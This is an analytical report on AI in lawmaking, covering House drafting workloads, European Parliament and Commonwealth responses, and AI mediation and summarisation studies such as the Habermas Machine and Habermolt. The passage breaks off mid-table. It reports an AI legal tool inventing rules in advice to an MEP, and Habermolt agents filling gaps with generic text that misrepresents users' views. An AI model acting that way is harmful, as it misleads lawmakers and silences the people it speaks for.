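The office was already busy. Burke (2025) reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in that time, so about two thirds of the bills the office prepared were never introduced.

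In March 2026, Burke repeated those totals to Congress and gave newer staffing figures, which Stan reports. The office had 68 attorneys in the last session of the 118th Congress and 78 in the first session of the 119th. Dividing the older workload by the newer staff would understate the load per attorney, so the table keeps the two separate. It assumes that an attorney works 4,000 hours in two years and spends all of them drafting.

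| Case | Bills and amendments in two years | Attorneys | Per attorney | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th Congress | 51,978 | 68 | 764 | 5.2 |
| Same volume, 119th Congress staff | 51,978 | 78 | 666 | 6.0 |
| Double the volume, 119th Congress staff | 103,956 | 78 | 1,333 | 3.0 |

In the 118th Congress, each attorney finished an average of about one and a half documents every working day. These can range from amendments that change one date to bills that run to hundreds of pages. If the volume doubled, the House would need 136 attorneys to give each document as much time as before, 58 more than it has now. The office usually hires four to six a year and planned to hire 11 in its best recent year.

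New attorneys also need teachers, since it takes years to learn to spot a missing clause or a familiar phrase that means something else in the tax code. Burke called this a "training bottleneck", because the people who know an area of law well enough to teach it are the ones drafting in it. The average attorney's experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. In the March 2026 figures, 58 percent had served for less than ten years.

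AI drafts could add to the work even if the number of requests stayed the same. If half the requests came as AI drafts, and each took 20 percent longer to handle than drafting from scratch, total work would rise by 10 percent. The extra work would occupy nearly eight attorneys, more than the six the office planned to add in the 2026 financial year.

Nobody has yet shown that AI has doubled the number of bills or requests to the office. Introduced bills rose from 6,536 in the 114th Congress to 10,564 in the 118th, but almost four fifths of that increase came before 2023, while chatbots were still barely available. Requests rose by 72 percent in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress compared with the same period in the 118th, but by only 5.7 percent over 13 months, so members had probably just asked earlier. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a statistical study by Decker, found that members had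 adopted AI widely but, after accounting for their earlier productivity, had not become more productive. It found no difference in their bills either. Decker's result and the lawyers' complaints can both be right, because a count of members' output would not include the hours an attorney spent repairing a draft.

### Why more drafts need not mean more laws

A bill still needs committee time, floor time and votes, and a chatbot doesn't add to any of them. If committee and floor schedules are already full, faster drafting only lengthens the queue. The delay for members also moves from getting text written to getting it checked.

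Burke told the committee that members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the annual defence bill for 2025 with the Rules Committee, which controls what the House debates. Burke said the House agreed to 338 of them, or about one in four. If members had used AI to file twice as many and the House had agreed to the same number, the success rate would have fallen to about one in eight, and somebody would have had to read nearly 1,400 more amendments.

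Many bills are introduced for reasons other than becoming law. Burke said that legislative proposals "serve a variety of legitimate goals", and a member may introduce one to please a group of voters or to start an argument. A rough draft may be good enough for these bills. The office has set up a "formatting only" track, in which it lays out a client's text correctly without any legal review. This is a sensible way to handle a queue because it frees attorneys for the bills that need them. But it also means that an AI draft can look like the office's work when no lawyer has read it, and a leader in a hurry may later put that text into a bill that passes.

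### Who gains from cheap text?

Understaffed members seem to benefit most. With a chatbot, one aide can draft an amendment overnight or do hearing preparation that a larger office would have assigned to three people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Copilot user's subcommittee also used AI to suggest witnesses and help write lawmakers' questions. A small opposition party could similarly offer a full alternative to a government bill instead of a list of complaints, which agonistic democrats would welcome.

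In the House, though, members could already get a bill written for free. They didn't get enough of an attorney's time, and chatbot drafts use up more of it. A junior member with no other lawyers has to wait in the longer queue. Lobbyists, who could always pay for drafting, gain because they can also pay to have the chatbot's drafts checked. A trade association can have its own lawyers correct a draft, find a member willing to introduce it, and ask only for formatting.

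AI drafting also helps people who want to obstruct a bill, because they can now write hundreds of amendments that differ enough to require separate answers. Even amendments that fail use up the majority's time. This advantage may not last, since a majority that receives thousands of amendments has a good excuse to limit how many amendments members may offer. The party leaders who choose which ones survive would then become more powerful, and members with a single serious objection would lose their chance to raise it along with the people who sent in hundreds.

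### Brussels and the Commonwealth

The European Parliament faces the same problem. On 4 November 2026, its president, Roberta Metsola, told members (MEPs) that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague", as Griera (2026) reports in *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*. An MEP who has to find support for an amendment learns what colleagues object to and may revise it, whereas one who generates 40 amendments alone doesn't hear those objections.

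Staff had also begun to find amendments that referred to laws that do not exist. In *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, Kitson (2026) reports that the Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, told members about an AI tool that had given an MEP incorrect legal advice, which legal experts needed two days to disprove. Chiocchetti presumably picked a bad case to make the point, but it is easy to see why disproving such advice can take so long. The tool only has to state that a rule exists, while the experts have to search everywhere the rule might be and then persuade a politician who liked the answer.

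In the guidelines it is writing, the Parliament's administration asks members to be open about using AI, keep confidential documents off public platforms and check all output thoroughly. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but MEPs have no such duty for speeches or amendments. The Parliament may have to change its Rules of Procedure to impose one. Disclosure would help checkers decide where to look first, but would not give them more time. Chiocchetti thinks AI could also help organise large numbers of amendments, which might recover some of the time that AI-written amendments take up.

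Drafters elsewhere in the Commonwealth are more hopeful about AI, because many of their countries have too few drafters. Michelle Daley, the new president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told the *Jamaica Gleaner* that AI is a tool that needs "a skilled artisan". In the newspaper's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), she says it can give a drafter a starting point for research where all the laws are online, as in the UK. Many Caribbean laws are not online, so a model asked about them has to rely on news stories and opinion pieces, and the drafter must then redo much of the research.

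Where a needed law is waiting only for a drafter, a good tool could speed up enactment, which it could not do in Washington. The person using the tool would also be qualified to check its work, whereas in the House an aide writes the draft and an attorney repairs it. Putting statutes online may be a more useful investment for Caribbean governments, since it would also help citizens and courts. Daley adds that some Commonwealth countries pass laws that nobody enforces, and drafting more laws would not fix that.

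### Zamboni's line between knowledge and judgement

In her warning, Metsola assumes that some parts of lawmaking belong to people and that others can go to software. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, proposes a way to divide them, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He distinguishes legislatures' epistemic functions from legislative judgement. The epistemic functions are acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. Legislative judgement means determining the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying choices in public and taking responsibility for them. Zamboni thinks AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions but that judgement should remain with institutions that have democratic authority.

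The weaker part of his argument is that legislation makes the future while AI's knowledge depends on the past. Human drafters also learn from old statutes and copy clauses from them, and a model can propose an arrangement that no country has tried. Responsibility is a better ground for the distinction, because voters can remove a member who chose a deduction that gives poor families nothing but have no such power over a chatbot.

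The two functions are hard to separate in drafting, because a single sentence can involve both. Finding every statute that uses the word "dependant" is epistemic work, while deciding whether a new benefit should cover a grandchild is judgement. An aide who asks a model for "a bill to help families with care costs" gets a draft that does both, and that includes a start date, a penalty and an income limit that nobody requested. If the member introduces the bill without noticing the income limit, the member has formally approved it, but nobody with democratic authority has thought about it.

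Who typed the text matters less than whether a member knowingly made each choice that a political opponent could dispute. By that standard, Hussey's method respected Zamboni's distinction very well, even though Hussey wrote nearly all the words. A chatbot could copy some of the method if staff told it to ask questions before drafting and to list the choices it had made. TaxProf Blog expresses a similar hope that repeated dialogue with AI could restore some of the expertise Congress has lost. But members would have to want the questions, and a chatbot that simply produces a bill is more convenient.

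The model's wording may influence even a member who makes every choice. Decker found that AI-written speeches were substantially more socially progressive, even after he controlled for the legislator's ideology, but found no such change in the bills. This suggests that members, or their lawyers, still control what they propose more closely than what they say about it.

Politicians have started to adopt rules that resemble Zamboni's. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 MEPs voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that accepts AI as support for lawmaking but not as a replacement for human political responsibility. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional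 amendment on 7 December to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A court applying such an amendment would have to rule on whether voting for an unread AI draft counts as human decision-making. Legislators have long voted for bills they had not read, so a ruling that it does not count would also call into question votes on bills written by people.

### Does cheap drafting favour the executive?

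Scheuerman's thesis that speed moves power from legislatures to executives fits some of this evidence. An agency's leaders can order staff to adopt a tool, and the White House can shorten its own reviews. Congress has to persuade hundreds of independent offices to adopt one, and its support agencies have to ask for money. Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked a House subcommittee to fund AI testing by those agencies. Roll Call (2026) reports that Senate staff could choose among three approved chatbots in April 2026 while officials assessed the risks of about 40 more tools.

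The thesis fits parliamentary systems better because executive civil servants play a larger part in developing policy there, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* notes, and the government usually has a majority to pass what they write. An AI tool that relieved overworked government drafters would mostly speed up the government's bills. Backbenchers and opposition parties would have chatbots too, but they would still have less time for debate.

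The evidence from the United States is more mixed. By July 2026, AI was already routine in many congressional offices, but the Transportation Department's drafting plan had produced no published rule that anyone could identify. Congress also has to write more explicit laws if it wants a particular result, because judges have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, makes this point in asking for more money for the legislative branch. A Congress that used AI well could settle details it used to leave to agencies.

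Congress lost most of its expertise for reasons other than speed. TaxProf Blog traces the loss to weaker committee chairs in the 1970s, polarisation and staff cuts in the 1990s, and later strategies built on gridlock. Congress could reverse some of this. The drafting office requested $18.4 million for 2026 and spends 93 percent of its budget on about 100 people. At that rate, the 58 extra attorneys needed to handle twice as many drafts would cost roughly $10 million a year, and training them would take much longer than finding the money.

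## Does an AI mediator win agreement at the minority's expense?

An AI mediator tries to predict which wording a whole group will accept, something a politician generating amendments alone does not find out. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). In the experiments, the revised statements gave dissenters slightly more weight than their numbers warranted, yet majorities gained members more often than minorities did. A group can apparently end up with a fair text and fewer dissenters, and it is not obvious whether the dissenters were persuaded or worn down.

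### From private opinions to a group statement

The machine deals with one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group usually has five members, who never speak to each other, and a round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
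4. The software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several winners.
5. Participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it.
7. The LLM uses the critiques to write new candidates, which go through the same predicted and real votes.
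8. Participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

Participants vote only on statements that have already won an election in which a model voted on their behalf, and they never see most of the candidate statements.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an LLM that DeepMind published in 2022. The team trained the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the smaller one on earlier participants' rankings. The smaller model gives each statement a score for each person. If statement A scores *a* and statement B scores *b*, the predicted chance that this person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent.

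In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the statements' support to this simulated election. If the model wrongly predicts a participant's opinion, it ranks the candidate statements incorrectly on that person's behalf, and the participant can lose a vote without knowing it. The researchers warn that this is more likely for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

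### Four members against one

The voting rule determines how much a lone dissenter's ranking affects the result. Suppose a group of five ranks three statements. Statement A keeps the voting age at 18, B lowers it to 16 for local elections only, and C lowers it to 16 for all elections. Four members rank them A, B, C, and the fifth ranks them C, B, A.

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. A beats both B and C by four votes to one, so A wins. If the results form a loop, as they did for the three committee members choosing a rent cap, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when an LLM has written 16 similar ones.

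A rule that protects the worst-off member ranks each statement by its lowest place on anyone's list. B wins because it comes second on every list, while A and C each come last on at least one.

The choice between these rules is political. Under Schulze, four people get their first choice and one gets their last. The protective rule gives the four their second choice so that the fifth doesn't get their last, and it would do this even if the fifth member's objection were frivolous or cruel. Before the software can run, somebody has to decide how much the others may be made to give up for one dissenter.

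Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the machine's predecessor on predicted scores instead. They combined the scores with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Each *u* is one member's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight the low scores get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, W is instead the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together), and as α grows further, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The table applies the formula to invented scores out of seven that fit the rankings in the example.

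| Statement | Each of the four | The fifth | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep 18 | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1 |
| B: 16 for local elections | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 3 |
| C: 16 for all elections | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2 |

The average selects A, and the other two rules select B. If the fifth member gave B a 6, the average would select B too, but Schulze would still select A because nobody's ranking had changed. One reason the 2026 paper gives for preferring rankings is that scoring treats one person's 6 as equal to another's and rewards people who exaggerate.

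When Bakker and colleagues compared their rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. The statements that did best on average already pleased the strongest dissenters more than rival models' statements did. The example has three clearly different statements, but an LLM told to find consensus may write 16 versions of B, or 16 of A, and then the choice of rule makes little difference. The 2024 machine did nothing to make its candidates diverse beyond excluding exact duplicates. The kind of statements the model tends to write may therefore affect dissenters more often than the voting rule does.

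Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to protect the dissenter while the statement is being written. Their software builds a statement a few words at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible continuation is under a model representing each member, and keeps the versions that best suit the least satisfied member. They tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, measuring how improbable each statement was under the least satisfied member's model. Their best method scored 2.87 and the Habermas Machine's own statements scored 15.69, where lower is better.

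That gap probably exaggerates the benefit. No human rated the statements, and the winning method had searched for text that scored well on the measure used to compare them. Blair and Larson also point out that a different LLM wrote the Habermas Machine's statements, which could make them look surprising regardless of their content. A version of the machine that used the same LLM as their method scored 9.67.

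### What the experiments measured

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 UK participants, most recruited through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers allowed for length.

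A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view. The test left out the critique stage, so the 56 percent figure compares only first drafts. It is also little evidence of how the machine would do against a professional mediator, because the human mediators were amateurs. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while the humans took several minutes.

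The critiques improved the statements. Across three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether people liked the later text simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers gave another 50 groups two kinds of second-round statement, one written with the critiques and one without. The groups ranked those written with the critiques higher.

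The researchers measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person joining the larger side adds 40. The average rose by about eight points after mediation, which is equivalent to one extra person joining the larger side in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60 percent of rounds.

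People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediation had some effect beyond showing people each other's opinions. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit, recruited them to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the expert testimony an ordinary assembly would have. Agreement within groups rose by a similar amount. Opinion across the whole assembly also shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example,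 rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

### The text moved one way and the people the other

The group disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. The researchers used a language model to place every opinion and every group statement on a line between "yes" and "no" for that question. They worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. If the majority's opinions were at 0 and the minority's at 100, a statement that gave the minority a weight of 0.29 would be at 29.

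The AI mediator does not exclude minority views from its statements, as measured by the weight it gives them. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues' explanation is that the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority criticised it, and the revision took the criticism into account.

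However, the measure records which way a text leans, and a text can lean further towards dissenters without adopting anything they asked for. Suppose the fifth member wants votes at 16 because people of that age can work and pay tax. A revised statement that says "young people deserve a stronger voice" but keeps the voting age at 18 may count as leaning further towards that member, even though it drops the argument about tax. To find out how often dissenters' reasons survived, someone would have to read the critiques alongside the revisions.

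The participants' own views, however, moved more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. This gap is more striking than it looks, because if people had changed sides at random, the minority would have grown more often, since the majority has more people who can switch.

Dissenters may have changed their minds because the majority had better reasons, or because they did not want to be the only one left. The researchers tested whether people moved because they had read too many statements leaning towards the majority. They found no link between how many of these a group saw and how far its members moved, so repetition is an unlikely cause. But even from a carefully balanced statement, the fifth member can learn that the other four disagree. In a survey after the sessions, participants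 almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, according to the 2026 paper. This is reassuring, though people do not always notice that they are conforming. The last ratings came at the end of the same session, so nobody knows whether the new views lasted. Asking again five weeks later, as Michael Neblo did, would have helped.

The assembly provides some evidence against a general pull towards the majority, because two views that started with less than half its support ended with more than half. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 percent, although the statistical evidence for the second shift was weaker.

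### Strangers with nothing at stake

The participants were paid strangers, and their agreements had no consequences. A landlord discussing an actual rent cap would have reason to overstate an objection, and a tenant would have reason to hold out for more. According to the 2026 paper itself, insincere opinions could distort the statements, people might learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use, and nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

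The questions were also milder than some political disputes. An LLM generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who cut them to about 5,500, partly by removing those that might provoke offensive comments. This was reasonable for the sake of the participants, but it means the results are least informative about the disputes in which a minority is most vulnerable, such as those about its own religion or right to stay in the country.

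A group also could not end a round by reporting that it had failed to agree. Even if participants gave every statement a low rating, the machine still returned one.

### Is agreement built in?

The machine's critics focus on that last limit. Nicolás Palomo Hernández, a political scientist, argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the design requires agreement, because a group that finds its positions irreconcilable counts as a failure. For Habermas, by contrast, a discussion could properly end without agreement. Wichers adds that the designers used convergence both as the machine's goal and as proof that it had worked. In her view, choosing to optimise for agreement is already a political act, and choosing a better objective would not solve the problem.

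The 2026 paper was first presented in April 2025, before either critic had published, but it already answers much of this. It says that "common ground" can include a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for the group's next meeting. It also says that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise and then approve or reject, and should not bind anyone.

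The first part of the reply is correct that an LLM can write an accurate account of how five people are split, and all five could endorse it. But the team trained the machine on what participants endorsed and rated highly, and did not test whether it described disagreements accurately. The criticism therefore applies to the machine's design, since a human mediator can announce that the talks have failed. The problem looks fixable, because the software could publish a statement only if enough members endorsed it, and otherwise publish the competing positions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the same machine highlight dissent.

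Wichers is thus too pessimistic about better objectives, but her second argument is harder to answer. Somebody has to choose the objective, and the people who lose out under the algorithm have no standing to challenge that choice. Publishing the code does not give them a vote on it. The chair of a citizens' assembly also makes choices that members did not vote for, but members can object during the meeting. Participants in the Habermas Machine's process can critique its statements, but there is no step for critiquing its voting rule.

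Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats its final agreement as closed to further challenge. The other half of the reply is that statements should not bind. This is convincing as far as the software goes, since it has no power over anybody. Whether a statement binds depends on the government or organisation that commissioned it, as it would with a human mediator's text, and an official who wants to end an argument can ignore that advice. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that somebody might misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus as unanimous, or use it to justify something otherwise unwarranted. An official would do the first of these by publishing the statement from the voting-age example without the fifth member's critique.

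Some of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms do not apply to the machine itself. He objects that an LLM and the designers set the agenda, but concedes that generating questions is not part of the tool, which could work on questions that participants chose. Organisers of ordinary assemblies usually set the question too. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. That fits the 2022 predecessor's main rule, which maximised average agreement, but the machine uses the Schulze method, which does not add up participants' satisfaction.

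### Can people deliberate without meeting?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the process counts as deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), he imagines people in separate pods, making policy by talking only to a machine. The machine avoids friction between people, but he thinks much of deliberation's benefit comes from that friction, because an opponent's anger can show what that person values. He complains that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. Palomo Hernández similarly points out that participants only have to write two short texts and evaluate two sets of statements, so nobody has to answer another person's argument.

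Tessler and colleagues cite Sætra and accept much of this. They say that people may be more candid in private, where nobody can judge them, and that it is an open question whether a good proposal requires trust. They also concede that without trust, people may support a policy in principle and then fail to carry it out. That concession is serious if Farrell and Han are right about kidney allocation, where they say years of having to deal with each other made patients and doctors willing to accept the result.

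Human mediators also isolate people. They have long met the parties separately, a practice called caucusing, which AI mediation copies. But they usually do this with parties who already know who their allies are. Suppose that 40 people in a 200-person assembly hold a minority view. That is enough to organise, but if the assembly is split at random into 40 groups of five, each group will have one of them on average. About 17 of the 40 will be the only dissenter in their group, and most of the rest will have a single ally there. None of them will learn from the process that dozens of others agree. Letting people with similar views confer before the AI writes anything would reduce the problem, but would add an hour or a week.

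Isolation could do more harm if the machine handled larger groups, as its designers hope. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. If a tenth of the residents hold a minority view and the organisers spread them evenly, every table has one dissenter and produces a statement that leans heavily towards the other nine. The machine then compares tables that all seem to agree. If the 100 dissenters filled ten tables instead, they would have ten statements of their own. The plan lets residents inspect the statements at every stage, but they would also need to be able to criticise them there.

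Sætra's other worry, which is specific to AI, is that people may examine a statement less critically if they believe the machine that wrote it is neutral. In the 2024 experiments, outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human ones to express the writer's own opinion. The 2026 paper treats this as an advantage, and suggests that human facilitators use the machine's drafts. Participants did not defer to the machine completely, since they criticised its statements and their criticisms improved the revisions. A good test would be to show two groups the same statement, tell one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did, and compare how many objections each group raised.

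### Being in the text and feeling heard

Later experiments suggest that people can contribute to the text and still feel unheard. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping a junior member who disagreed with more senior colleagues. In one, an AI passed the junior member's views to the group anonymously, as messages from the AI. In the other, the AI produced its own counterarguments. Junior members whose views went through the AI felt frustrated and marginalised when the group disregarded the messages, while those in the other condition were notably more satisfied. Senior members noticed that the AI's stance sometimes drifted towards the group's consensus, which made the AI less credible.

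The Habermas Machine makes everyone anonymous, so a dissenter would not stand out as the only person speaking through software. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a weight of 0.36 as proof that dissenters were satisfied. An anonymous contributor cannot take credit for an argument or defend it when the group dismisses it.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI in live chats where groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities, either on their own or with an LLM facilitator that used one of two styles. Participants rated how far they "felt heard" at 4.5 on average without the AI and 4.4 with either style, which is no real difference. This discussion was easy to facilitate, so a more divided group might have shown a larger effect in either direction.

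None of these studies uses new participants to repeat the original measurement of how much weight minority views received. The finding therefore still rests on the builders' own experiments, although they have made the data public.

### Sending an agent instead

The Habermas Machine speeds up mediation, but people still have to spend 15 minutes on each question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of that time too. Michiel Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. On Habermolt, an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins deliberations on its own at intervals the user has set. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements and can add one if an important position seems to be missing. The website selects the winning statement with the Schulze method and recalculates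 the result whenever an agent or a user changes something.

By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745. Those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

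This is probably because the agents fill gaps in their notes with what an LLM would normally write on the topic. Some users may just have similar views, but the difference between the two methods suggests that this does not fully explain the result. If the agents do fill gaps this way, a minority view can disappear before anybody votes, and a fairer voting rule could not bring it back. In the Habermas Machine, the fifth member at least wrote the dissent personally.

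Low and colleagues also had two AI judges compare ten ways of producing a final statement. The tests included whether each agent would recognise the statement as its own and whether a policymaker could act on it. The website's own method did best on recognition, but the judges scored it 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical usefulness. A single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement close to everyone's view tends to be vague. But the judges disagreed sharply about whether agents would recognise the specific statement. On that test, one judge preferred it to a plain summary 26 percent of the time and the other 87 percent, so the trade-off between recognition and usefulness may be milder than Low and colleagues suggest. Both judges gave low recognition marks to a method that looked for distinctive minority positions, which is expected when the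 test counts how many agents recognise themselves.

The site's main protection is that users can correct anything their agent has said. A weekly email shows each user the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked. When a user corrects an agent's notes, the change affects only future deliberations, so someone whose agent had misstated their view in 50 past deliberations would have to find and fix each opinion by hand.

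## Do minority views survive AI summaries of public responses?

People who answer a government consultation rarely get to correct the summary of what they said. An AI mediator like the Habermas Machine lets dissenters criticise its draft, but a consultation summary goes to officials, and someone whose objection was left out may never know. Two studies from 2025 found that LLM summaries cover some people's views less well than others'. The British government has used an AI tool to sort responses about the water industry, but the accuracy scores it quotes are very weak evidence of how well the tool handles rare views.

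### Does the summary represent me?

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

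Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six people rating each one. After writing their own opinion on the question, they scored the summary from one to five on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. These raters had not contributed to the summaries, so a low score for representation did not always mean the LLM had summarized badly, because a sample of ten opinions might not have included the rater's view.

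To test 18 models on many more opinions, the researchers trained a small model on most of these ratings to predict how well a summary represents a given opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the ratings they had held back, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. That is only moderate, but the best general-purpose LLM they tried as a judge reached about 0.20. In 2025, at least, officials could not rely much on one chatbot to check another's summary.

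The 18 models had similar overall scores, between 0.55 and 0.62. Their summaries improved as the number of input opinions rose to about 100, but not beyond that.

### Two kinds of minority view

Zhu and colleagues identified minority views in two ways. First, they asked 1,000 new people about US tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted everyone who said "yes" as a minority. Every model represented these people less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. The researchers think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people held minority views on tariffs than on AI.

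For the second, the researchers used software to look for opinions unusually far in meaning from the others, across all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point, compared with 0.001 when they picked opinions at random. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, which included both GPT-5 and a model small enough to run on a phone. All of these models are more than a year old, but the gap barely depended on a model's ability, so better models may not close it by themselves.

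These methods can pick out different people. Someone may wrongly believe that few Americans share their dislike of tariffs. An unusual text may give an uncommon reason for a common position, or may just be irrelevant. Neither method is based on social group, so the results do not show whether summaries neglect migrants or disabled people, for example.

An average gap also doesn't show what happened to individual opinions. Suppose an opinion that the summary omits scores 0.4 less than one it includes. A gap of 0.08 could then mean that the summary omitted one minority opinion in five, or that it mentioned all of them a little vaguely. Slight vagueness would hardly matter to an official looking for objections, but an omission could hide a serious flaw in a proposal. Any short text that gives each view space in proportion to its support will probably show some gap. The small judging model may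 also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to the order of the opinions as another bias. But when they tested two models on sets of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's position in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it.

### Speakers in the middle of the debate

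Order mattered a great deal when LLMs summarised European Parliament debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five LLMs summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. They chose those years because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts.

The researchers first needed a better way to score a summary. In their test example, John wants to spend money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. A standard measure of similarity gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, and only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. So the researchers had another LLM read only the summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the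 paraphrase 0.56. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them correct.

The simplest way to summarise a debate is to give the LLM the whole transcript at once. The researchers compared this with hierarchical summarising, in which the LLM first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. In the one-level version, it then combines these summaries into a summary of the debate. In the two-level version, it summarises all the positions together, then all the arguments, and so on, before combining the results.

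The table shows the scores that the study's regression implies for speakers at different points in a debate. A higher score means the summary preserved more of the speech and credited it to the right person.

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
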